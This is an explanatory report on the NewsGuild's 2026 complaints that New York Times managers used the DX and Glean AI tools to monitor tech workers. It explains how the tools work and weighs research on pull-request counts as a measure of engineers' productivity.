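# The NewsGuild's complaint that the New York Times used AI to monitor its tech workers

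## The dispute, the two sides and the complaints filed

On 21 May 2026 the NewsGuild of New York, a union local that represents media workers, filed three complaints against The New York Times Company. Two were grievances, which are formal complaints that an employer has broken a labor contract. The third was an unfair labor practice charge, filed with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB, or "the Board"), the US agency that enforces private-sector labor law. The union acted for the Tech Guild, its unit of about 700 engineers, designers, product and project managers, and data analysts at the newspaper. The NewsGuild accuses Times managers of using AI software to monitor and judge these workers, failing to notify the union, and refusing to answer its questions about AI. The Times disputes that account.

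The complaints became public on 27 May in a NewsGuild of New York press release, *NewsGuild of NY, Tech Guild take legal action* (2026), which referred only to unnamed "AI programs". The same day, Sato's *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times* (2026), published in The Verge, identified them as DX, which measures engineering work, and Glean, an AI search tool for a company's internal documents. Its account of how managers used the two tools relies on the Tech Guild, and mainly on Benjamin Harnett, a Times software engineer who chairs the unit's generative AI committee. The Times did not answer Sato's specific questions about either tool, so almost all public information about their use comes from the union's side.

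### The Tech Guild and its first contract

The NewsGuild of New York has three bargaining units at the Times, each of which negotiates separately with the company. The Times Guild covers more than 1,500 editorial, ad sales and support employees. A smaller unit covers Wirecutter, the company's product-review site. The Tech Guild, the newest of the three, covers the people who build the websites and mobile apps. Its members include product managers and project managers, but they do not legally count as supervisors. The Board's definition of the unit excludes supervisors, and the Tech Guild describes all its members as individual contributors.

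The unit went public in April 2021 and asked the company to recognize it. Management declined ten days later, according to the timeline in the Times Tech Guild's *Let's build the future of journalism together*, so the union petitioned the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) for an election in August 2021. On 3 March 2022 the Board counted 404 votes for the union and 88 against, out of 591 eligible employees. It certified the union on 11 March, according to the NLRB's case record, *The New York Times Company* (2021). Axios' *New York Times tech workers vote to unionize* (2022) reported the NewsGuild's claim that this was the largest union of tech workers with bargaining rights in the country.

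Certification obliges an employer to bargain but not to agree to anything, and the first contract took almost three years. The two sides first met in July 2022. Members staged a one-hour lunch walkout that December and a half-day walkout in October 2023, and in September 2024 they authorized a strike with 95 percent in favor. They struck for eight days, from 4 to 11 November 2024, which included the presidential election, and asked readers to honor a "digital picket line" by not using the Wordle puzzle or the Cooking app. Benton (2024) reported for Nieman Lab, in *The New York Times tech guild's election-week strike is over*, that the strike ended without a deal. The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 11 December, and members ratified it on 19 December with 93 percent voting yes. The contract runs to 2028.

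The union's announcement of the deal, *NY NewsGuild, NY Times Reach Tentative Deal on Historic First Tech Contract* (2024), lists "just cause" first among the gains. This means the company must have, and be able to prove, a fair reason before it disciplines someone. The announcement also lists "process and transparency protections" for performance reviews. The Tech Guild's own list adds protections on generative AI and, most important for the 2026 dispute, defined procedures for grievances and arbitration. Until December 2024 the tech workers had no contract, so they could take a complaint to the Board but could not file a grievance. The two grievances of May 2026 rest on that contract, which was then seventeen months old.

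The contract also gave members the right to bring a union representative to disciplinary meetings. Nearly 100 members have pledged to serve as stewards, the co-workers who fill that role. The Tech Guild told Sato that managers had cited DX statistics in recent disciplinary conversations. A steward at such a meeting would hear this firsthand, but the public has only the union's summary.

### How a grievance differs from a charge

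A grievance is a dispute about a private agreement, and the whole process can take place in private. The union tells the employer which terms it thinks the employer has broken, and the two sides try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the union can take the case to an arbitrator, a private judge chosen under the contract, whose ruling binds both sides. The arbitrator hears evidence of what managers did and decides whether it violated the contract.

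Arbitration over AI can end with an employer withdrawing software. Axios' *NYT union tells management its AI standards are "woefully inadequate"* (2026) reports that journalists at Politico and its sister site E&E News won an arbitration in 2025 over management's introduction of AI tools. Hoodline's *Times Staff Cry Foul Over Alleged AI Snooping Inside Midtown HQ* (2026) cites a NewsGuild report that Politico later agreed to shut down two AI products. The Tech Guild has a different contract, so the case is a poor guide to how an arbitrator would read the Times's clauses.

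An unfair labor practice charge rests on federal law, and a union can file one whether or not it has a contract. The Board's regional office investigates. The office may dismiss the charge, the parties may settle, or the office may issue its own formal complaint and bring the case before an administrative law judge. Getting to a complaint can take more than a year. In June 2022 the same union filed a charge with the same regional office against Nexstar Media Group, which operates the New York television station WPIX, also over withheld information. The regional director issued a complaint in October 2023, almost sixteen months later, and the case then went to a judge, Lauren Esposito, whose decision gives these dates.

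The two procedures overlap when a union needs information to pursue a grievance. The employer often holds that information, and federal law can compel the employer to hand it over. Bloomberg Law's *Case: Labor Relations/Refusal to Bargain* (2026) summarized a Board ruling on such a dispute, published three days before the Times filings. A Florida gaming company had disciplined two employees and then failed to let their union view video of the incident. The Board held that the union needed the footage to represent them in the grievance process and that withholding it broke the law.

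### What each complaint alleges

The union makes different accusations in its grievances and its federal charge, and much of the coverage has blurred them. In the grievances, it alleges that managers broke the contract by using AI programs to surveil members and monitor their performance, and that they failed to notify the union. Its press release lists these two accusations together, without assigning one to each grievance. The federal charge is narrower and does not include the monitoring accusation. The NLRB's case page, *The New York Times Company* (2026), lists a single allegation, "Refusal to Furnish Information."

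If the Board upholds the charge in full, it will find that the Times owed the union answers about AI and did not give them. That ruling would not settle whether any manager used DX or Glean to judge anyone, or whether doing so would be wrong. Only the grievances raise those questions, and an arbitrator would decide them under the contract if the case went that far.

Some of the confusion between the charge and the grievances began with the union's press release. Its subheadline says the union filed both over the use of AI to surveil and monitor members, but the text further down separates the two correctly. A story by TheStreet made the opposite mistake. *New York Times Guild has bold new AI fight with management*, the version published by the Miami Herald, lists the refusal to hand over information as the second of two violations in "the grievance," although it later explains that the charge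 and the grievances will proceed separately.

Reports have also confused the two units. Hoodline, in an article marked as AI-assisted, wrongly attributed the grievances to the Times Guild, citing the New York Post. The union filed both grievances for the Tech Guild, as Flood (2026) reported for Fox News in *New York Times accused of deploying AI surveillance on tech staff*. The Times Guild had also asked the company for information about AI while bargaining over a new contract. The NewsGuild of New York says that the Times refused and that the union filed a separate charge over that refusal.

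The mix-up is understandable, since both units belong to the same local, have the same employer, and had complained to the Board about unanswered questions on AI. On 20 May, the day before the Tech Guild filings, the Times Guild had also rallied outside the newspaper's headquarters with AI protections among its demands.

The Board's records identify the union, the NewsGuild of New York, but not the bargaining unit. This report treats the charge of 21 May as the Tech Guild's because its date and single allegation fit the union's description of that charge. Another case page, also titled *The New York Times Company* (2026), records a charge that the union filed on 19 May. That charge alleges bad-faith bargaining and coercive rules but does not mention withheld information, so the page does not show that this is the Times Guild's charge about AI.

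### From the first request to the filing

On 26 March 2026, the union and the Tech Guild sent the Times an information request, a written demand for facts that a union needs to bargain or enforce its contract. They asked about the company's past and current use of AI, uses it was planning or considering, and the effects on employees and their workflow. They wrote again on 22 April and sent what the union calls a "final notice" on 6 May. The union filed the grievances and the charge on 21 May. The Board's record confirms the date of the charge, but the date of the grievances comes from the union because those documents are private.

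The NewsGuild of New York says it made three requests and that the Times "refused to respond" to them. But the union also describes their content as that of a single request, and the phrase "final notice" suggests that the later letters were at least partly reminders. The Times also uses the singular, "this Request for Information." The union complained to the Board 56 days after the company received the first letter.

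The union says it had received no answer to its request, and the Times appears to agree, since it said on 27 May that it would respond. The union took the silence as a refusal, while the Times maintained that a response was still coming. The federal charge centers on the legal question of whether eight weeks is too long to answer a request of this breadth.

### The Times's reply

Times spokesperson Danielle Rhoades Ha told Sato by email that the company disagrees with the characterizations in the grievances and will respond through its "normal contractual process." She wrote that it would answer the information request "in due course," as it had done with "80+ other RFIs [requests for information] from the Guild in recent years." Fox News received the same statement.

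The Times objects to how the union describes events but does not give its own account of them, so its response neither denies nor admits that managers used the tools on individuals. An employer that may have to defend itself before an arbitrator has good reason to save its account for that hearing, and the contract gives it a procedure for answering. Readers can conclude that the Times contests the accusation, but they cannot yet tell which parts of it.

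If the figure of more than 80 requests is right, the Times deals with such requests routinely, and one late reply looks more like a backlog than a policy of refusing to answer. But the figure comes from the company, and "the Guild" could mean the Tech Guild or all three units together. It also doesn't show how quickly or fully the company answered. The union had filed an earlier charge against the Times in October 2024, which, according to the NLRB, also alleged a refusal to provide information.

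Harnett's stated position is milder than the press release, in which the union's president, Susan DeCarava, wrote of workers "under attack." He told Sato that workers should have a say in how the company deploys AI and that the unit does not want it kept out of the workplace. The contract's AI language already sets up a discussion committee, according to Isaac Aronow, a Times Guild negotiator whom the national union, NewsGuild-CWA, interviewed for *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times* in early 2026. Aronow said that colleagues in the Tech Guild had found such language inadequate unless it required the union's agreement and was strictly enforced. So the unit was dissatisfied with its main AI clause some time before it alleged a breach of contract.

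### Where the complaints stand

As of early December 2026, no further response from the Times is public, nor is any settlement, hearing or ruling on the grievances or the charge. In mid-2026 the Board listed the charge as open, with no entry after the filing. The NewsGuild of New York published nothing further about the case in its news archive through the end of November, though it published other statements about the Times, including a September protest against a possible deal between The Athletic, the company's sports site, and the prediction market Kalshi. The Times Guild's contract talks were also unresolved in the autumn. Its members handed out fliers at the newspaper's 175th anniversary gala on 17 September, with AI protections among their demands (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*).

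The lack of news is weak evidence of how the complaints have fared. Six months is a short time for a Board case, judging by the WPIX charge. The union tends to announce its victories, and on the day it publicized the Times complaints it also announced a settlement for workers whom Condé Nast had fired or disciplined, so it would probably have announced a clear win over the Times in the same place. But a grievance that the two sides settled quietly, or one still waiting for an arbitrator, might leave no public record.

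## What DX and Glean do, and when their use becomes monitoring

In its grievances, the union accuses Times managers of surveillance through "AI programs," a phrase that covers two different products. DX counts what engineers do, while Glean finds and summarizes what employees have written. Both makers publish detailed manuals on what a customer can do with the software, but nothing public describes which features the Times bought or how it set them up. The manuals can therefore make the union's account more or less plausible but can't confirm it.

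### What DX reads and counts

Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, owns DX and sells it to companies that want to know how well their engineering departments work. DX combines records from the systems engineers work in with employees' survey answers.

Many of the records come from GitHub, a service where engineers store code and review each other's changes. Engineers submit finished work as a pull request, a set of code changes that colleagues comment on before someone merges it into the shared code. According to DX's *GitHub* setup page, the software collects pull requests, reviews, comments, issues (tickets that describe bugs and tasks) and the list of an organization's members. It does not read the source code. The resulting log shows who submitted each change, who reviewed it and when.

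DX also connects to task trackers such as Jira and Linear and to AI coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor, according to its post *Our commitment to data neutrality*. In a follow-up post, *Update on our commitment to data neutrality*, DX announced better tracking of each user's Copilot activity and new reports on spending on tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill. In spring 2026 Atlassian announced another data source, a small program on developers' machines that identifies which code an AI assistant wrote.

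The surveys usually run every quarter. DX's *Snapshots* guide describes questions for engineers, product managers and designers, such as whether they have time to focus, how long they spend in meetings and how much time AI saves them. Written comments carry the author's name. DX argues in *Why are comments non-anonymous?* that this lets leaders act on what people tell them. Commenting is optional, and commenters choose whether their whole company or only their team and its lead can read what they write.

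DX uses all this to produce four headline measures, the "Core 4": speed, effectiveness, quality and impact. Speed matters most in the Times dispute. DX's *PR throughput* page defines it as the number of merged pull requests in a period divided by the number of engineers who contributed. DX excludes pull requests by bots and adjusts for people who join or leave, so an engineer who joins a team halfway through January counts as half an engineer that month. A team of ten that merges 30 pull requests in a week scores three. For a single engineer, the divisor is one, so the score is the number of pull requests that engineer merged.

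DX counts someone as a developer only if they have submitted at least one pull request. Many of the Tech Guild's designers and product managers would therefore have no pull-request count, and the union's complaint about those counts mainly concerns its engineers.

### Where the "industry standard" comes from

DX lets customers compare their numbers with benchmarks for other companies. The 2025 benchmarks were the latest available when the union filed its complaints. For these, DX combined data from its customers and from research panels, then divided the results by industry, job and company size. Each new segment covered at least 30,000 people, at least 200 organizations, or both.

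In every segment, a customer can choose the median, the 75th percentile or the 90th percentile as the benchmark level. DX's *Benchmarks* guide recommends the 75th as a good target for most organizations. The customer's administrators decide which segment and level appear by default. An "industry standard" quoted in a meeting could therefore be the median of one group of companies or the 75th percentile of another, and an engineer could be above the first and below the second.

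The benchmarks also describe companies, so a manager who holds one engineer to them is comparing a person with the averages of whole organizations. When DX presented its first Core 4 benchmarks on its podcast in 2024, its founder, Abi Noda, said the data was aggregated by company and gave an overall median of about 3.5 merged pull requests a week. Most of that data came from engineers' own estimates.

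The benchmark also changes from year to year. Fu's *2026 DX benchmarks are now available* reported in July 2026 that pull-request throughput had risen nearly 20 percent from the 2025 benchmarks, with a noticeable increase after Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. An engineer who matched the 2025 figure and kept the same pace would now be about a sixth below the new one.

### Whether DX can single out one person

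DX can report data on individual workers. The version of its *Individual contributor metrics* dated 8 June 2026, eighteen days after the union filed, lists six reports with such data, including a work log, a breakdown of results by person, and each person's use of AI tools and the cost of that use. The current version adds the share of a person's code that AI wrote and records of sessions with AI coding agents.

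Customers decide who sees these reports, with settings ranging from everyone in the company, through administrators and team leads, to nobody. A customer that chooses "Nobody" has to ask DX's support staff to reverse it. The main dashboard shows individual figures beside team figures by default, according to DX's *Dashboard* guide, so a company that wants to measure only teams has to switch the individual figures off.

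DX can also replace the names of selected employees in reports with the word "Hidden". One reason DX gives for using this setting is an agreement with a works council, an elected employee body that in some countries has a say over workplace technology. The setting does not cover Data Studio, where users write their own database queries, so anyone with access to Data Studio may still be able to identify those employees.

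DX sends managers a weekly alert called *Pulse*, which compares their team's past seven days with the 21 days before. If a manager turns on the category for individuals, the alert can flag a team member who "may need support," for instance after a large drop in throughput. The stated purpose is to help, but a manager could also use the alert to start a disciplinary file.

DX's help page on performance assessment quotes several researchers who warn against using metrics to judge individuals, and then explains how to do it. A manager exports the results by contributor to a spreadsheet, converts each measure to a scale of 0 to 100 and combines them into a weighted "Performance Index." DX recommends comparing people only with peers in similar roles and giving colleagues' ratings at least a quarter of the weight. It also recommends that only upper management see the reports, because developers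 who learn of them may start to game the numbers.

Noda, DX's founder, has been much stricter. He told the programmer Kent Beck, in *Developer Productivity Metrics*, that one of three key principles is "Never measuring metrics like diffs per engineer at the individual level." (A diff is a set of code changes, much like a pull request.) He said DX builds this rule into its product, which is hard to reconcile with manuals that explain how to export throughput by contributor. If the union's account is right, Times managers did something Noda has ruled out, though DX's software makes it easy.

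### How Glean finds and writes an answer

Glean helps employees of large companies find information without wasting time working out which of many applications holds it. It gives them one search box and a chat assistant that answers questions in ordinary sentences.

Before anyone asks a question, Glean uses programs called connectors to copy titles, text, comments and attachments from a company's applications into a searchable index, according to its description of how they work. Glean's *GitHub Enterprise Server* page lists what it collects from GitHub: pull request descriptions and the discussion beneath them, issue threads, wikis, commit messages and the code itself.

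The connectors also copy the list of people allowed to open each item and, where possible, record who edited, viewed or shared it. Glean then matches identities, so that a GitHub username and an email address lead to the same employee. The result is a map of how people, documents and activity relate to each other, which Glean's *Key terms* calls a knowledge graph. This matters to the dispute because it lets a user search for a person across every connected application.

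When someone asks a question, Glean identifies which applications are likely to hold the answer and retrieves relevant passages. It often fetches email and calendar entries directly from the source at that point, because they change quickly or a company may not want them all in the index. It then passes the passages to a large language model, which writes a reply based on them. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation. The reply usually includes links to the sources so the reader can check it.

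Glean applies the copied permissions when it retrieves documents. Glean's *Core security principles* page states without qualification that if users can't open a document in its original application, Glean won't show it to them, cite it or use it to answer their questions. GitLab, a software company and Glean customer, gives its staff the same assurance in its *Glean End User Guide*. Group chats are an exception of sorts, because text that Glean retrieved for one participant stays available to the others.

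### What the union says managers did

Harnett told Sato that the Times first announced DX internally as a way to improve the developer experience. He said management's stated goal was to measure the company as a whole. In the months before the filing, the data became "more personalized," as Sato put it, and managers began to apply benchmarks to individuals. Harnett said that people in disciplinary situations are now told their pull-request numbers and how far they fall below the industry standard. He called this "a de facto quota."

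This is the best supported of the union's claims about the tools. Harnett describes something that happened to people the union represents, in meetings a steward may have attended. DX's manuals show that the software can easily produce such figures. Still, the union has not published a disciplinary notice, a screenshot or an account from anyone who was disciplined, and the Times did not answer Sato's questions about how it uses either tool.

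The numbers in Harnett's example also don't match DX's published ones. He imagined a manager telling an engineer that one pull request a week was 25 percent below standard, which would put the standard at about 1.3 a week. DX's 2024 median was 3.5, and one a week is about 71 percent below that. The Times may have used another benchmark, but Harnett's wording ("per week, per whatever") suggests that he was giving the gist, so his example is better evidence of the kind of remark managers made than of any actual figure.

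The claim about Glean and individual performance is weaker because it concerns what a manager could do. Harnett said that if he drafts a document about a feature or comments in a file that Glean covers, a manager could ask the tool about his performance or contributions. Glean's manuals support his account, within limits. The manager's results could include a comment on a pull request that the manager can open, but not a draft that Harnett has kept private. Sato's article contains no example of a manager running such a search.

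Glean's maker encourages managers to use the product for evaluation. Its library of ready-made prompts includes *Summarize peer feedback*, which asks the assistant to help prepare an employee's performance review by comparing colleagues' comments with the expectations of the job. The *Glean Agents* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by MIT, also lists performance reviews among the advertised uses of Glean's automated agents. The use that Harnett fears is therefore an ordinary one for the product, which makes it more likely that some manager has tried it but is not evidence that a Times manager did.

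The union's third claim is an inference. The Tech Guild told Sato that the style and format of recent disciplinary notices suggest that managers generated them with Glean. Style might reasonably raise the suspicion that an AI wrote a notice, but it is poor evidence of which AI. Although employees who use Glean every day may well recognize its usual layout, many AI systems write alike, Glean can run on models from outside providers, and a human resources template can also produce stiff, uniform prose.

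The Times holds two kinds of records that may provide better evidence, but the public has seen neither. Glean can give customers a log of searches and chats, so the Times may be able to establish whether managers looked up particular engineers or asked for draft notices. DX's access settings would show who could see individual results.

### Where the AI comes in

Sato's article describes both DX and Glean as AI tools, and Harnett objected in the NewsGuild of New York's press release to "AI analysis and proxy metrics." "Proxy metrics" fits DX better than "AI analysis" does, since someone with access to GitHub could count pull requests by hand. But DX does use AI for some features. DX's guide to the Core 4 says that AI sorts pull requests into bug fixes and new features, and DX's *Accurately measure engineering output* page advertises TrueThroughput, a version of the count in which AI gives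 complex changes more weight.

| DX feature | How it works | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| PR throughput | Counts merged pull requests per engineer | None |
| Developer Experience Index | Scores survey answers | None |
| Defect ratio and innovation ratio | Give the share of pull requests that fix bugs or add features | Sorts the pull requests |
| TrueThroughput | Counts pull requests, weighted by complexity | Sets the weights |
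| Pulse | Compares the past week with the three before it | None described in the comparison itself |
| DX AI chat | Answers questions about the company's data | Writes the answers |
| Agent Experience | Scores a developer's session with an AI coding agent | The agent gives the scores |

Agent Experience comes closest to an AI that judges people. After a session, the coding agent rates whether the developer set a clear goal, gave helpful feedback and kept the task to a sensible size. Atlassian presents this as a way to find out what holds agents back. The union has not alleged that the Times uses it. The figure in Harnett's example appears to be a plain count. But TrueThroughput is the first measure on DX's list for assessing individuals, so managers who followed its advice would have relied on more AI than that example suggests.

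### Four cases

Monitoring here means collecting or consulting data about an identifiable worker's activity in order to judge that worker. This excludes productivity statistics that don't identify individual workers, as well as looking up who wrote a document in order to ask them about it.

A dashboard that shows how many pull requests a team merged last month isn't monitoring in this sense, because it is meant to assess the team and nobody on it is identifiable, even though the software collected the data person by person. In small groups, however, individuals can still be identifiable. DX gives the example of a ten-person team with a single back-end developer, where anyone who filters the team's results by that role sees one person's work. DX can hide results for fewer than three people to prevent this, but the feature is still in early access and customers have to request it.

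If a manager takes one engineer's numbers from the same data and reads them aloud in a disciplinary meeting, that is monitoring on any reasonable definition. The data and the software are the same as before, but someone has now used the numbers to judge a person. If the figure is a plain count, AI did neither the watching nor the judging, because DX kept the tally and the manager decided what it meant. Of these cases, this is the one the union describes most concretely, and it involves the least AI.

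Whether a manager's search in Glean counts as monitoring depends on what the manager asks and why. A manager who asks what an engineer has contributed since March, with a performance review in mind, is monitoring that engineer, while one who asks when a feature will launch is not, even if the answer draws on the engineer's notes. In the first case, AI does a real part of the monitoring, since it selects which traces of the engineer's work the manager sees and how to describe them. If the manager asks whether the work has been good enough, the model will probably offer an assessment, and a busy manager may adopt it. Harnett told Sato that Glean generates falsehoods and sends people on "wild goose chases." The links in Glean's answers let a manager catch such errors, but only if the manager opens them.

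Whether a warning letter written with AI involves monitoring depends on what the manager typed. A manager who has already decided to issue a warning, supplies the facts and asks for a polite draft has used AI only to write. According to Glean's explanation of its source settings, one setting allows this without searching company documents or the web. An employee may find such a letter insulting, but it involves no monitoring beyond whatever the manager did to gather the facts. If the manager instead asks Glean to find examples of missed deadlines and write them up, the letter comes from a search about a named person. The two letters could look the same, which is another reason the style of the notices reveals little about whether monitoring took place.

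### Is this just supervision?

The Times has not publicly defended the practices the union describes, but an employer could make a good argument for them. Pull requests, design documents and code comments are work records, made on company systems for colleagues to read, and managers have always looked at them. Glean shows managers only what they could already open, and its summaries save them time. Consulting the record may also be fairer to the employee than relying on memory or gossip, especially under a contract that requires the company to prove its reasons for discipline.

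This argument is largely persuasive for a single search. When a manager wants to know why a project failed, reading the engineer's pull requests is part of the job, and it makes little difference whether the manager finds them through GitHub or Glean. The search still meets the definition of monitoring, but so does much of what any supervisor does. Whether the Times contract restricts such a search is a separate question.

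The argument weakens as searching gets easier. A manager who has to search five applications will do so when there is a reason to, but one who can get a summary of anybody's year by typing a sentence can do it for every employee, out of curiosity or to support a decision already made. Glean's permission rules don't address this worry, because they control which documents a manager may see, not whether software can gather all the permitted ones about a particular person.

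DX is even harder to describe as a faster way of reading the files, because it creates a number that does not appear in any pull request or document, an engineer's distance from an industry benchmark. That number depends on data about other companies and on which companies the Times's administrators chose to use. If Harnett's account is right, the company had told its engineers that the purpose was to learn about the organization. Engineers who accepted the tool on those terms, and perhaps answered its surveys candidly, would have had no reason to expect its figures in a disciplinary meeting. Harnett objects to that change of use. In his interview with Sato, he accepted that the data could reasonably show the staff how they were doing, but complained about "the way that they're using it."

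## Whether pull-request counts can measure an engineer's work

Harnett told Sato that blanket metrics flatten the work of the unit's members. He said the numbers correlate neither with the quality of that work nor with how many features an engineer delivers. Together with his remark about a de facto quota, this makes an argument with three premises:

1. The number of pull requests an engineer merges does not track the quality of the work or the features delivered.
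2. When a manager reads that number out in a disciplinary meeting and compares it with an industry benchmark, the benchmark works as a quota.
3. A quota of this kind changes how engineers work, for the worse.

If all of this is true, managers who use the counts this way are hurting the newspaper's software as well as its engineers. Research strongly supports the claim about quality, at least for individuals. The claim about behavior is supported more by reasoning than by measurement. The benchmark may work as a quota, but that depends partly on what managers said in meetings that no outsider has seen.

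### What a merged pull request shows

A plain count gives every pull request the same weight, although some take far more work than others. Epoch AI, a research institute, used a language model to estimate how long a person would have needed to produce individual merged pull requests without AI, and sorted them into categories from under six hours to more than 48. An engineer who spends two weeks on one change in the top category averages half a pull request a week, while a colleague who fixes a small bug every workday averages five.

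A merge also doesn't prove that anyone else thought the code was good. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests that developers had written with AI help for public GitHub projects. Those developers merged 95 percent of the pull requests themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from any other account. Many companies require a colleague's approval before a merge, so the figures would probably differ at a newspaper. Even then, a merge shows only that a reviewer approved the change.

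DX's own data gives Harnett some support. Reock's *State of AI Impact in Engineering*, a July 2026 DX report on more than 500 organizations, found that financial companies merged the fewest pull requests per engineer and reported the highest software quality. Technology companies merged more than traditional industries such as retail and manufacturing, but their engineers rated quality lower in every quarter. These are comparisons between companies, and the quality scores are opinions, so they can't show that speed harms quality, but they do show that a high count is a poor guide to quality.

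Uber now tracks how many features its engineers ship. The same report quotes Uber's Abhishek Tibrewal as saying, "PRs measure activity, features measure value." Over the year the report covers, DX's customers merged considerably more code, but the share of time their engineers spent on new features rose only from about 57 to 58 percent.

Pull-request counts do carry some information, so Harnett goes too far if he means that they carry none. Flournoy, Lee and Wu (2025), in *No Silver Bullets*, studied a year of records from 11,398 contributors at 216 organizations. They measured cycle time, the time between opening a ticket for a task and finishing it. People who merged more pull requests tended to have shorter cycle times, and the same person tended to finish tasks faster in months with more merges. The link was modest but clear. An engineer who merges very little may well be stuck.

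Researchers also use merged pull requests as a measure of output, but they usually compare large groups, or the same people before and after a change, so that hard and easy assignments roughly balance out. A manager who looks at one engineer can't rely on that balancing. If that engineer spent the spring replacing an old payment system, the count mostly reflects the assignment.

### What the main frameworks recommend

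The best-known guidance on measuring developers is *The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (2021), by Forsgren, Storey and colleagues. SPACE stands for five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Pull requests count as activity, as do commits (saved changes to the code) and code reviews. Forsgren, Storey and colleagues advise companies to measure at least three dimensions and to include at least one measure of how people perceive their own work, usually from a survey. Adding commits to a dashboard that already counts pull requests doesn't help much, since both measure activity.

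Forsgren and colleagues write that activity metrics "should never be used in isolation either to reward or to penalize developers." Someone may have a high count because they have good tools, or because they are working nights to make up for bad planning. An engineer with a low count may be spending time on mentoring, brainstorming, architectural advice or pair programming, where two people write one piece of code together. Developers also don't always choose their tasks, so even a measure of business impact may reflect who got the important project.

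An older approach, DORA (short for DevOps Research and Assessment), avoids the problem by measuring how an organization delivers software instead of scoring individual engineers. It tracks how often the organization releases software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure and how quickly service recovers. DORA also leaves out most of what happens before an engineer saves a change. *DORA Really Needs Some SPACE* reports that Nicole Forsgren, who helped develop DORA, said in a February 2025 interview that it "only goes from commit to production."

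One reason companies still count pull requests is that the alternatives are hard to use. Margaret-Anne Storey, who co-wrote the SPACE article, told The Pragmatic Engineer's *DORA, SPACE and the need for a new approach* that many organizations struggle with SPACE because it is broad and difficult to apply. Storey later worked on DX's Core 4, which includes a pull-request count. DX's guide describes the count as a measure of team output.

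### One pull request a week

Harnett's example of one pull request a week, 25 percent below standard, implies a standard of about 1.33. That is much closer to DX's more recent medians than to its 2024 median, beside which it looked too low. DX's *AI assisted engineering Q4 impact report*, which covers late 2025, gives a median of 1.4 merged pull requests a week for developers who did not use AI. Reock gives a 2025 median of 1.42 for TrueThroughput, DX's complexity-weighted count.

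When the standard is only 1.33 merges a week, an engineer who meets it can still look slow by chance. As an illustration that uses no data from the Times, suppose an engineer's true long-run rate is exactly 1.33 a week and merges arrive at random. The number of merges in a period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. If the expected number is λ, the chance of exactly n merges is e^(−λ) × λ^n / n!. The risk that the engineer looks slow through bad luck is the sum of these chances for every count at least 25 percent below λ.

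| Period | Expected merges | Count at least 25% below | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.33 | 1 or fewer | 62% |
| 4 weeks | 5.33 | 4 or fewer | 38% |
| 12 weeks | 16 | 12 or fewer | 19% |
| 26 weeks | 34.67 | 26 or fewer | 8% |
| 52 weeks | 69.33 | 52 or fewer | 2% |

Over a month, an engineer who fully meets the standard has more than a one-in-three chance of appearing to fall at least 25 percent short of it. Over twelve weeks, the period DX uses to calculate the metric for its regular reports, about 19 of every 100 engineers working at exactly the standard rate would still appear to fall that far short.

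Real merges probably bunch together more than in this simple model, around releases and between holidays, which would make chance swings larger. Swings would be smaller for an engineer who deliberately works in small, regular steps. Flournoy and colleagues found large swings in real data on cycle time, where one person's average for a single month could be a poor guide to that person's longer trend. They urge great care in comparing people within an organization, or even with their own past.

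The choice of comparison group also creates uncertainty, which more weeks of data cannot remove. According to Reock, the weighted count in the second quarter of 2026 was about 1.2 a week in traditional industries and 2.1 in technology companies. An engineer with a weighted count of one would be 17 percent below the first figure and 52 percent below the second. The count varies as much by size, from about 1.2 at organizations with 750 or more engineers to 2.2 at those with fewer than 100. The Times is a media company that builds its own apps, so a manager could argue for comparing it with either industry group.

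### How AI tools have changed the count

AI coding tools generally increase pull-request counts, though by very different amounts. Microsoft engineers began using two command-line coding agents widely in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), the largest recent study of AI agents inside a company, followed tens of thousands of these engineers for about four months. The researchers estimated that engineers who adopted an agent merged roughly 24 percent more pull requests than they would have otherwise. Engineers chose whether to adopt one, so the estimate depends on how well the researchers accounted for differences between adopters and non-adopters. The researchers also caution that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers.

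Randomized experiments avoid self-selection. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, in which access to an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26 percent. Less experienced developers gained more. In a trial with early-2025 tools, 16 developers took 19 percent longer with AI on tasks they chose themselves, although they believed it had made them faster.

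The evidence on quality is less encouraging. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025) compared code repositories whose main language GitHub Copilot officially supported with repositories in other languages. After Copilot's introduction, the supported repositories had 4.3 percent more pull requests and 17.7 percent more added lines of code. They also had 2.4 percent more rework for the same number of pull requests, which means more reviewing for colleagues. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) also found that open-source projects that adopted the AI editor Cursor had a short-term rise in speed and a long-term rise in code complexity.

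AI can also produce unwanted pull requests. Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) note in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* that AI agents create pull requests quickly and easily, but that projects have merged these less often than human ones. They analyzed 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a project would accept the change.

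Hua's study suggests that merge rates can also fail to reflect an improvement. When a US export directive made the Claude Fable 5 model unavailable for 19 days in June 2026, most of its users switched to an older model that scored about 11 points lower on a coding benchmark. Their pull requests were merged almost as often as before. The estimated difference was 1.4 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Hua suspects that the stronger model made no difference to everyday tasks. But these developers already merged more than nine in ten of their pull requests, so the merge rate had little room to rise even if the stronger model produced better code.

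AI use makes a pull-request benchmark harder for a manager at the Times to interpret. In DX's late-2025 data, people who used AI every day merged a median of 2.3 pull requests a week, compared with 1.4 for those who didn't use it. That gap partly reflects differences between the engineers who use AI heavily and those who don't. DX's *New data* followed companies over time and reported that AI use rose 65 percent while the median company's throughput rose only 8 percent. An engineer with a low count may therefore be slow, use AI less than others, or work in a part of the code where AI helps less.

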